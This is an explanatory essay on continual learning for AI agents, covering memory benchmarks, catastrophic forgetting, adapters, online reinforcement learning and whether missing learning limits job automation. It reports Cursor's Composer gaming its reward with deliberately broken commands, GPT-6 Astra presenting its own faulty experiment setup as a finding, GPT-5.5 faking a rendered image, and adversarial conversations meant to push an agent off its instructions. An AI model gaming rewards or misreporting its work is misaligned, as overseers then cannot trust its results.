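All five agents found good solutions sooner when they had their history, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better ones. A quarter of the way to the deadline, agents with their history led those without it by an average of 24 points. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Most of the benefit came from reaching a first working solution sooner or from that first solution being better. Qin and colleagues found no general improvement in how well the agents refined it afterwards.

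The two strongest models had less room to improve, which may explain part of this. Some of the 20 points they were missing may be out of reach because the data are noisy. Still, a researcher is supposed to get better at finding solutions, as well as faster at starting. In a separate test, Qin and colleagues gave agents written summaries of earlier experiments, either from the same sequence or from an unrelated one. With Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds improved the final results by similar amounts, so the summaries may have helped more through general good practice than through anything specific to the problem.

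*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that weren't designed to reward learning. The study used two existing benchmarks and ran up to 20 personal-assistant tasks or 40 bug fixes in a single session. On average, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two points of their usual scores, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 points. All three wrote 20% to 60% less output per task. On the bug fixes, they opened fewer files and started editing sooner.

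The agents became faster with experience, but their success rates didn't rise. A programmer who had already fixed 39 bugs in one codebase would probably fix the next one both faster and more reliably. The agents also reused bad shortcuts. One agent wrote and saved a script for fetching contacts that stopped at 130 records, then used it again on later tasks where it could miss people.

A longer context window made the results worse. With a million-token window, which let the agents keep almost all of the raw history, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points below its fresh-start result on the bug fixes, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points below and DeepSeek 15.1 points below. Plain context did well in Continual Learning Bench, however. The difference is probably that those sequences had a useful pattern to find, while here most of the history was irrelevant to the next bug.

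Froger and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on sequences of assistant tasks, rewarding it for later results as well as for the current task. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposed similar training for writing better notes. On the bug fixes, which the model had never trained on, it still scored 6.0 points lower when it worked in one session with its history than when it worked without it. When the same model was trained on separate tasks instead, the drop was 21.9 points. Habits for managing experience can therefore transfer to a different kind of work, as that proposal requires.

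### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" during 2026, which ends in less than a month. His forecast is hard to score because he didn't say what would count as "satisfying".

The companies did sell agents with better memory. By May, Anthropic's tools for building agents could store a user's preferences and editorial rules. By August, according to the blog post *SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* (2026), OpenAI's Codex was generating and pruning its own memories, which it kept for at most 90 days. *Continual Learning Exam* also describes memory and skill workflows in Codex and in Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork. None of these features changes the model's weights.

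This may be enough for someone who only wants an agent to stop repeating a mistake she has corrected. The bank experiment suggests that it often works, though even Sonnet 5 solved only about half of the tasks on the fourth attempt. Some agents already meet the weak standard, which requires lasting improvement without serious loss, on some tasks.

Other people meant much more by a solution to continual learning. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer in January that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and add what it learned without overwriting old memories. Agents now partly meet the first requirement by writing their own notes. In these studies, they went wrong on the other two when they kept mistaken beliefs, reused a faulty script, or lost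 old lessons while rewriting their instructions.

A fair test of Douglas's forecast might require an agent to capture most of the available gain on new tasks without being given the answers. No result here comes close, and the best on Continual Learning Bench is about a quarter of the available gain. However, none of these comparisons includes the strongest models on sale in December, and almost all keep the weights fixed. On the published evidence, Douglas was right that agents would get better at keeping what users tell them, but so far wrong if he meant that they would learn a job as people do.

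## Learning by updating the model's weights

Almost all the agents in those tests had fixed weights. The bakeries' accounting firm could instead train its agent's model on the day's invoices every night, so that the lessons no longer took up room in the context window. If Byrnes is right that a frozen network can't build up new concepts, some kinds of expertise require something like this. The training would use gradient descent, the same method that produced the model. But new training damages old skills, and a day's work seldom shows what the right answer was. Models also need many examples, and each customer might need its own weights.

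### Why new training damages old skills

Catastrophic forgetting can happen in a model with only two weights, *a* and *b*. Suppose the model gives each invoice a score:

score = *a* × *d* + *b* × *k*

Here *d* is 1 if the invoice includes a delivery charge, and *k* is 1 if the client is the bakeries. A score of 1 means "use code 6200" and 0 means "use another code". Both weights start at zero. The firm trains the model only on delivery charges from the bakeries, where *d* and *k* are both 1 and the right score is 1. Since both weights contribute equally to every error, gradient descent raises them equally and stops at *a* = *b* = 0.5. The model now gets the bakeries right, but its score for a law firm's delivery charge has risen from 0, which was correct, to 0.5, because nothing in the training data penalised the change to *a*.

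A language model's skills share the same billions of weights, so training it on something new can damage skills it already has. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of factual questions fell by 89%.

Smaller training steps don't solve the problem. In a variant with a simpler training algorithm, the model trained with the smallest steps scored 0.36 on the trivia and 0.14 on the separate questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Much larger steps raised the trivia score to 0.65 but lowered the score on the separate questions to 0.01. Steps ten times larger than those reduced both scores to zero. A larger model might not help either. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for training agents while people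 use them, cites research that found worse forgetting in larger language models.

### Replay, add-on weights and sparse updates

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. If the new data also includes the law firm's invoices, with a target of 0, gradient descent moves *a* back to 0 and *b* to 1, and the model gets both clients right. However, the developer has to keep the old data and replay more of it as the model's experience grows. Lin and colleagues also point out that deciding what to replay is harder for language models because they go through several rounds of training.

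LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set beside them. It replaces a table of weights *W* with

*W′* = *W* + α*BA*

where *B* is a tall, thin table, *A* is a short, wide one, and α sets the strength of the change. If *W* has 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so together they contain 81,920 weights, or about 0.5% as many. Taking the adapter off restores the original model exactly. While it is on, though, it affects every input, and in the trivia experiment LoRA still cost the model 71% of its score on the separate questions. Earlier research had found that LoRA forgets less than full training but also learns less.

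Sparse memory fine-tuning tries to change only the weights that are specific to the new material. In the two-weight model, this would mean training *b* and leaving *a* alone. Lin and colleagues did it as follows:

1. They replaced one of the model's layers with a memory of a million slots, of which the model uses only a tiny fraction for each token.
2. They ran the new text through the model and counted how often it used each slot.
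3. They compared these counts with the slots that the model used on 1,000 batches of ordinary text.
4. They trained only the slots that the new text used unusually often, such as the top 500, and froze everything else.

For the comparison, they borrowed a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words:

score(*i*) = (share of uses that go to slot *i*) × log( (*N* + 1) / (*nᵢ* + 1) )

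*N* is the number of ordinary batches, and *nᵢ* is the number of those that use slot *i*. Suppose a slot accounts for 10% of the uses but appears in all 1,000 ordinary batches, perhaps because it helps with punctuation. Its score is 0.1 × log(1), which is zero, so training doesn't change it. A slot that accounts for 5% of the uses and appears in only nine ordinary batches scores 0.05 × log(100.1), or about 0.23, so training can change it.

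With this method, the model learned the trivia at least as well, and its score on the separate questions fell by only 11%. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to already pretrained models. It again found little forgetting, whereas full training severely damaged the models' mathematical reasoning.

These are good results for facts. Lin and colleagues found that a typical fact depended on 100 to 500 slots, so the rule about code 6200 could probably have its own slots. They hope the method will also let coding agents improve with practice, but they tested it only on questions with short answers. A skill like an editor's sense of timing affects nearly every cut she makes, and it may not fit into a few hundred slots that other skills seldom use.

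### Layers that change at different speeds

A different approach is to build a network whose parts learn at different rates. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) observe that today's models have only the fastest and slowest rates. The attention layers respond to every new token, while the feedforward layers, which hold much of the model's long-term knowledge, never change after training. They compare this to anterograde amnesia, the condition of the bookkeeper who couldn't form new memories.

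Their design includes layers that update at rates between the extremes. In the bakeries' agent, for example, one set of layers might update after every few invoices, another every week, and a third every few months. The fast layers would learn the exception for imports on the day the bookkeeper explained it. If the exception kept coming up, the slower layers would gradually learn it too, while the effect of one strange invoice would fade. If later work then overwrote the exception in the fast layers, the slower ones might still hold enough to restore part of it.

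Behrouz and colleagues built a model of this kind, called Hope, and tested it on tasks that included learning a new language and answering questions about new documents. They describe the results as promising and the designs as proofs of concept. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) make a stronger claim in *Introducing Nested Learning*, where they present the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. Showing that it completely avoids forgetting would take much more evidence than one experimental model can provide.

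According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton was referring to the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation when he called forgetting "totally curable". Ordinary backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, so that gradient descent can adjust the weights to reduce it. After long training on changing data, many of a network's units contribute almost nothing, and the network becomes worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. Continual backpropagation keeps a running estimate of how useful each unit is to the rest of the network, and regularly replaces a few of the least useful with new random ones. A new unit's outgoing connections start at zero, so adding it barely changes the network's output. The algorithm also protects the new unit from replacement for a while, so that it has time to become useful.

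This keeps a network able to learn, but it protects old skills only indirectly, by replacing units that few of those skills depend on. So the algorithm does less about forgetting than Sutton claims. He and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

### Finding the lesson in a day's work

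Even if a model never forgot anything, training would still require a way to choose what it should learn. On an ordinary day, a model might make 300 invoice entries and receive two comments from the bookkeeper. If training rewarded every entry she didn't correct, the model would also learn the mistakes she missed.

The agent could check its own work, but the check has to be accurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 entries are wrong, and the agent catches half of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the correct ones. It flags 50 real mistakes and 45 correct entries, so nearly half of its corrections would teach it something false.

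Many training methods also depend on repeating a task. In a common one called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If four attempts at a task earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. With only one attempt, the reward equals the average, so the advantage (the reward minus the average) is zero and the model learns nothing. An agent that emails a real supplier has this problem because it can't send several versions of the email and start again each time.

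Self-distillation is one way to avoid this problem. After the bookkeeper comments on an entry, the developer shows the model her comment and has it reconsider the same entry, token by token. The developer then trains the model to behave more as it would with the comment, even when it doesn't have it. This method needs only one attempt and some written feedback, but it works only if the model uses the comment sensibly.

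The coding company Cursor gets its signal from users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how it updates its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version.
2. It converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. A training run adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version to make sure that it hasn't become significantly worse.
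5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

The company had already used the technique on Tab, its model which suggests code as a programmer types. Tab learns from whether users accept or reject its suggestions, and it handled over 400 million requests a day, according to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025).

In live comparisons with Composer 1.5, the updates made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures. The gains are modest, but they come from real work instead of a benchmark.

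Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor originally threw out examples in which the model got a tool command wrong, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by producing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the number of edits falling and changed the reward. Exploits like these are why Greenblatt wanted self-verification to be robust, and even real users' reactions didn't fully prevent them.

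Composer also learns differently from an employee because it pools lessons from all of Cursor's users. A programmer who explains her company's conventions one day can't expect the model to apply them the next. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations. They also expect that as agents take on longer tasks, feedback will become less frequent but clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

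Factory maintenance has a clearer signal, because a machine either breaks down or keeps running. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. These were specialised prediction models, though, and most office work involves broader tasks with less clear results.

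### How much a model learns from each example

The bookkeeper's trainee learns code 6200 from one remark, whereas Composer needs billions of tokens per update, partly because users' reactions are a noisy signal. In the trivia experiment, Lin and colleagues filled each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. A small firm can paraphrase its rules too, but it can't produce a billion tokens of experience with the bakeries.

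A model can learn more from limited experience by training on it repeatedly. Fallah and colleagues do this in CLaaS ("continual learning as a service"), which stores an agent's recent attempts and their rewards. A separate process repeatedly draws random samples from the store, trains a LoRA adapter on them, and loads the new adapter into the running model. But old attempts come from earlier versions of the model, so they become misleading as it changes. With one training algorithm, keeping attempts for longer improved results up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50.

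The test used 100 simulated conversations in which a second model tried to talk the agent into breaking its instructions, and adapted its attacks as the agent improved. A program judged every response. The agent, a small model named Qwen3-8B, followed its instructions 27.2% of the time before training. Putting examples from earlier conversations in its context window gave a final score of 24.1%. Training by self-distillation raised the score to 75.2% and caused about half as much forgetting. On conversations it hadn't encountered, the trained agent averaged 61.2%.

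That is a lot to learn from 100 conversations, but few jobs have a program that evaluates every response. The system also used two high-end H100 chips, one to run the agent and one to train it, which is a lot of hardware for such a small model.

### Separate weights for each customer

If a developer trains one model on every client's invoices, the model might reveal one bakery's flour prices to a rival, or apply a bakery's accounting codes to a law firm. Training a separate adapter for each client avoids both problems. The developer can also remove what the model learned from a client by deleting that client's adapter, whereas removing it from shared weights is difficult. But the developer then has to train, store and test thousands of adapters, and may have to retrain them for each new model.

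Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, found a way to make an adapter from a document in less than a second. Their method builds on context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a document as it would if the document were in its context window. This normally takes a fresh training run for every document. Doc-to-LoRA instead trains a second network, *H*, once on a large collection of documents, so that it can turn any new one into an adapter directly. Training makes this difference as small as possible:

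difference between *p*(answer | question, document; θ) and *p*(answer | question; θ + *H*(document))

The first term is the original model's probabilities for each possible answer when given the document. The second is its probabilities without the document but with the adapter.

On a standard reading test, the adapted model scored 82.5% as high as the same model with the text in its context window. Ordinary context distillation took more than 100 seconds per text and scored lower. In another test, Charakorn and colleagues hid a four-digit number in long documents and gave them to *H* in pieces. The adapted model recalled the number almost perfectly from documents of up to 40,000 tokens, although its context window held only 8,000.

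The main experiments used a model with about 2 billion weights. By October, *Internalizer* (2026) had applied the same idea to a model with 284 billion, using documents of up to 4,096 tokens. With the adapter, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of a document's tokens, each from only the preceding text, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. This measures how well the model can recite a document, which is easier than using its contents at work.

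In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) warn that storing one adapter per document may be unsustainable when new documents keep arriving. They instead combine the second network's intermediate results for several documents, then produce a single adapter from them. They found that this consistently worked better than merging finished adapters.

Doc-to-LoRA updates a model's weights with little compute, but it trains an adapter to imitate the model with the document in context. If a model couldn't understand linear algebra by reading a textbook, a model using an adapter that perfectly copied that behaviour wouldn't understand it either. The method mostly saves space in the context window, and somebody still has to write a good document.

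### Context, weights or both

If notes and weight updates both help, an employer might want to use both. In November, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using one 9-billion-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four settings. The agent fixed bugs in one codebase, organised files through a set of simulated apps, took measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repaired queries to one financial database.

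For each task, the agent made a round of 16 attempts, and only this first round counted towards its score. It could then learn from those attempts before going on to the next task. To learn in context, it kept records of earlier successful attempts. To learn in its weights, it trained a LoRA adapter with GRPO. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

| How the agent learned | Bug fixes | Files | Laboratory | Database | Average |
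|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Most of the improvement came from managing context. Adding weight updates to the best way of managing context raised the average by only 2.2 points, which could be partly chance. But GRPO raised the average with all four ways of managing context that Mirtaheri and colleagues tried, and by as much as 6.3 points with one. Self-distillation, which did so well in CLaaS, was less reliable here, and when it was used alone the agent did slightly worse than with no learning.

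The two kinds of learning also changed the agent's behaviour differently. With earlier attempts in its context, the agent spent less time looking up how the apps or the codebase worked, but it also skipped checks that the current task needed. In one task, it had to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. An agent that learned only in context asked each roommate for $31.25 and finished without checking. An agent with both kinds of learning asked for the correct $29.75 and read back all three requests before finishing. Across the experiments, agents that combined GRPO with context generally kept the shortcuts and made more of these checks. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they haven't shown the extra checking caused the better scores.

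CLaaS found the opposite, with training working far better than context. The most likely reason is that the agents had to learn different things. Much of what helps with a codebase or a set of apps is information, such as where a function is, which an agent can read from a record. Resisting an attacker who keeps changing tactics is more of a habit, and examples of old attacks may not help much with new ones. If so, the bakeries' agent should keep code 6200 in its notes and use training to become more careful about checking totals. This is a guess based on two studies of small models, and neither tested how well agents keep their general abilities over months of such training.

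### A difference of degree

Greenblatt replied to Patel that reinforcement learning differs from human learning only in degree. An AI could learn from its own judgement and from people's feedback, as humans do, and both its ability to check its own work and its sample efficiency can improve gradually.

The evidence so far fits this description fairly well. Composer's broken commands are an example of a learner exploiting its reward, and its need for billions of tokens shows how little it learns from each interaction. Neither problem looks insurmountable for reinforcement learning. But the description may be incomplete. Another participant in the discussion argued that people also learn long tasks by picking up new strategies they can put into words, and that an agent would have to be good at choosing what to learn.

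Someone also asked Greenblatt for evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more sample-efficient. He expected better algorithms and smarter models to help, and thought AI companies had probably made substantial gains, since they had strong reasons to. But he acknowledged there wasn't great public evidence of this. He thought companies could keep training models while they were in use, but didn't because it was a practical nuisance and wouldn't yet improve performance much.

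He then compared the computation involved. He put a human lifetime of thinking at about 3 × 10²³ operations, and in 2025 he expected AI companies to be doing training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon:

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300

If an AI learned as efficiently as the most capable people and needed no more computation than a brain, one such run could therefore give it about 3,300 lifetimes' worth of learning. Greenblatt thought such an AI would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. So until AI is vastly superhuman, it must either learn less from each example than people do or need much more computation per example to match them.

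Greenblatt concluded that AI would probably become very capable, and even automate AI research, before it learned as efficiently as the best people. Besides pooling experience, it could make up for slow learning by building its own practice tasks and using more computation when feedback is scarce. If he is right, an AI that met Patel's 2032 standard by cheaply learning any office job as fast as a person would soon be able to do far more than edit video well, and companies may find useful workers among AIs that learn much less efficiently than the standard requires.

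These figures are rough, but the argument doesn't depend on exact ones. A lifetime total of 3 × 10²³ operations implies about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, and estimates of the brain's rate vary by several orders of magnitude. If the true lifetime total were 100 times higher, the run would still equal 33 lifetimes. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would equal about 330 lifetimes on Greenblatt's original figure.

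The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any lifetime began, so an AI may have to use some of its computation to catch up. And 3,300 lifetimes of learning require enough experience to learn from. Developers can generate almost unlimited practice in programming or mathematics, but the bakeries receive only 40 invoices with delivery charges a month.

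## Whether missing learning is what holds back the automation of jobs

Suppose two podcasts each try an AI editor and then go back to human editors. At the first, the AI's clips were better than a new employee's on the first morning, but six months later they hadn't improved, while the employee's would have. At the second, the AI's clips were poor on the first morning, even though it had read the show's whole archive. Only the first case supports Patel's claim that the lack of learning is the main obstacle.

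Something other than missing learning may be holding back the automation of jobs. Models may be too unreliable for long tasks, too bad at using software, or not capable enough in general. Or they may already be good enough, and firms may be slow to use them.

### Failures on the first day

In 2025 Greenblatt thought that something other than missing learning held AI back in most useful tasks. Coding agents at the time couldn't match a programmer who had three hours for a job, and he thought this was mainly because they were bad at working as agents or generally confused. A programmer has little time to learn on the job in three hours, so missing learning can't explain much of that gap. He accepted that it might be what held AI back in Patel's podcast work.

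Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests his view against paid freelance work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The benchmark leaves out work that needs direct contact with clients or long-term evaluation, and each brief is self-contained, so an agent doesn't need six months with the client to do well.

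When the index launched in 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects, incomplete work in 35.7%, and corrupt or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%. An agent that remembered every previous client would still have failed in these ways. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) says that in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

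No agent had gained any experience with the clients, so this improvement came from better models and harnesses. So Greenblatt was right about self-contained projects.

An agent that gets each step of a long task right 99% of the time finishes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% a step, it finishes 90% of the time. A better model can therefore make a useless agent useful, even if the agent doesn't learn on the job. *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026) reports a similar effect in a test of 26 coding tasks. The newer model solved 71% on the first attempt, compared with 53% for the older one, as failures partway through a run nearly disappeared.

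Task length matters less in other kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects take humans longer. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

A simulated working day is closer to a job. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of nine-hour days in which responsibilities changed and the agent had to follow the organisation's rules. Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. At Fable's rate, an office manager would fail to complete about three working days every two weeks. The score doesn't show whether Fable would fail less often with practice.

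Unreliability and poor learning can also be hard to tell apart. In the discussion of Greenblatt's reply, one participant pointed out that some long tasks need only the result of the previous step, while others need everything the agent has learned so far. When Claude played Pokémon, it got stuck in loops and had to relearn things dozens of times. On a benchmark, this would count as failing a long task, but better memory might have fixed it.

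The Center for AI Safety considers computer use the weakest skill of current agents. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and produce a realistic picture from its 3D model of the design. The 3D model was crude, and GPT-5.5 faked the picture with an image generator. Newer systems are better with software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. But poor computer use can't explain why Patel's models chose mediocre clips from a transcript, since that task involves only text. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) also points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

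**General ability.** Models still fail most of the hardest professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 19.3%, and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. Kan and colleagues chose fields where the most expensive models should be worth paying for, and safety filters lowered some of the scores, so these scores are a poor guide to routine office work.

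GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, covers more ordinary work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the top score as of February as 74%, meaning that experts rated the model's work as good as a professional's or better in about three out of four tasks. Newer models mostly have scores on GDPval-AA, a variant in which an AI judge compares models with each other. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Opus 5.5 slightly beats Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, but the variant can't show how either model compares with a person.

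Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are one-shot. The agent gets a single prompt and hands in its work, with no follow-up questions and no knowledge of the company's wider plans. They therefore expect agents that score well to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more of their time delegating and checking. The benchmarks also can't test whether an agent would do better in its second month than in its first.

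### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI, a research group, avoided some of these problems by testing models on work its staff do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the standards Epoch applies to its employees, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including those two, met the employee standard.

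Two of the October failures are relevant to learning. In one, Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a cluttered chart, while a designer at Epoch made a clean one. Better memory between sessions wouldn't have helped, because the examples were already in the context window. But a large part of learning a new job is seeing what examples have in common, so the failure partly supports Patel.

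GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Checking its own work this badly ruins a model's first day of work, and it would also make it harder for the model to learn from that day.

Hong and colleagues found that the models were generally better at clearly defined tasks than at those needing judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Some of this might improve if the model got to know its user, although a good freelancer usually understands a brief from a stranger.

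Epoch removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. The model became good enough through its developer's training, without practising at Epoch.

None of these studies isolates the effect of learning. To do that, Epoch would have to run each agent for several months, once with its history and once without it, and give a new employee the same assignments.

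### Whether firms are just slow

Patel rejects another explanation, that the models are already good enough and companies need time to adopt them. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called it "cope" for missing capabilities. Borrowing a comparison from Byrnes, he argued that skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants fit into a new economy straight away, without waiting decades for firms to reorganise around them, and that an AI that could do what they do should fit in just as fast.

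Patel thought such an AI would be even easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes and pick up whatever other copies had learned. Hiring a stranger is risky because it's hard to tell whether they will be good at the job, but an employer could start another copy of an AI it had already tested. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel estimated that AI companies' revenue was about four orders of magnitude lower. He concluded from this gap that the models were nowhere near as capable as the workers.

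The best reply is that the comparison works for an AI that can do everything the immigrant can, but not for today's uneven models. Offices, contracts and laws already suit people, so the immigrant can attend a meeting, sign for a delivery and take responsibility for a mistake. Her manager also has a fair idea of what she might get wrong. If an AI is better than she is at half the job and much worse at the rest, the firm has to divide the job differently and set up checks before it benefits. The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay with electric motors, which raised productivity only modestly until factory owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around them. Integration can be slow even for immigrants, as when a foreign-trained doctor waits years for a licence.

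On this view, firms are slow to adopt AI partly because the models' abilities are uneven, so adoption and ability aren't really separate explanations. The reply also exposes a gap in Patel's argument, since low revenue is evidence that models can't fully replace workers, but not that missing learning is the reason. An AI that learned perfectly but couldn't operate a spreadsheet would also have low revenue.

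People have been quick to try AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that close to 53% of the population used generative AI within three years, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a fifth of workers said that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, at 7.1% of respondents, followed by reading work documents and maintaining records.

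This is some evidence for Patel's view, because it suggests that people hand over a task soon after AI can do it. However, giving a chatbot a spreadsheet is much easier than reorganising a claims department, and the survey can't show how long the reorganisation would take.

### What experience is worth to an employer

The economist Gary Becker distinguished between general skills, which are useful to many employers, and firm-specific ones. The bookkeeper's knowledge of sales tax is general, while her knowledge of code 6200 is specific to the bakeries. Models get a lot of general knowledge from training, so Patel's argument depends heavily on how much firm-specific knowledge is worth.

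Economists have tried to measure this through returns to tenure, which is how much a worker's pay rises with time at one employer, separately from the effect of her total years of work. These returns are hard to estimate because people stay longer in jobs that suit them, and those jobs may have paid better from the start. Robert Topel estimated in 1991 that ten years with one employer raised a typical American man's wage by more than 25%. Joseph Altonji and Nicolas Williams re-examined the question in 2005 and estimated about 11%. Gueorgui Kambourov and Iourii Manovskii (2009) found that five years in the same *occupation* raised pay by 12% to 20%, and that time with the same employer mattered relatively little once they accounted for time in the occupation.

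These figures are some evidence against Patel's view. If most of an experienced worker's value came from knowing her firm, we might expect pay to rise faster with tenure. Much of what she learns seems to apply across her occupation, and a model might learn that in training.

But pay probably understates the value of specific knowledge. The bakeries don't have to pay the bookkeeper the full value of knowing code 6200, because no other client would pay her anything for it. Becker expected the firm and the worker to share the benefit. The estimates also cover several years, while a new employee may learn most of what she needs in the first few months.

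*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, directly measured the output of 5,172 human customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. The company gave the agents an AI assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant read each customer's chat as it happened and suggested replies, which the agent could use, change or ignore.

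On average, workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced workers improved by about 30%, while the best and most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Workers with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't.

The result partly supports Patel, since people without AI took many months to get good at a fairly routine job. But it also supports Amodei, because the assistant had learned from records of the company's chats, including what its best workers did, and could pass on some of their skill almost at once. So records can hold a substantial part of what people learn from experience, at least in work that consists of text chats with customers.

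But engineers had to train the assistant on this company's conversations to give it that skill. Patel considers such purpose-built training too expensive for most small tasks, though it was worth doing here because thousands of people were solving similar problems. The small effect on the best workers may mean that they had little to learn from the assistant, but it doesn't show the limit of today's systems, because the assistant used a model from the GPT-3 family, several generations behind those on sale now. The study also doesn't show whether AI could have held the job alone, because the assistant helped people instead of replacing them.

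### An editor's first fifteen months

A simple example shows how learning and model upgrades might interact. Suppose a podcast measures the share of an editor's clips that it can use without changes. A new human editor starts at 50% and improves by 8 percentage points a month until she reaches 95%. An AI editor starts at 70%. The figures are invented, and the table gives the usable share in percent:

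| Month | Human editor | AI that never improves | AI with upgrades | Upgrades, but no firm-specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 74 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| 4 | 82 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| 6 | 95 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| 9 | 95 | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| 12 | 95 | 70 | 90 | 85 |
| 15 | 95 | 70 | 95 | 85 |

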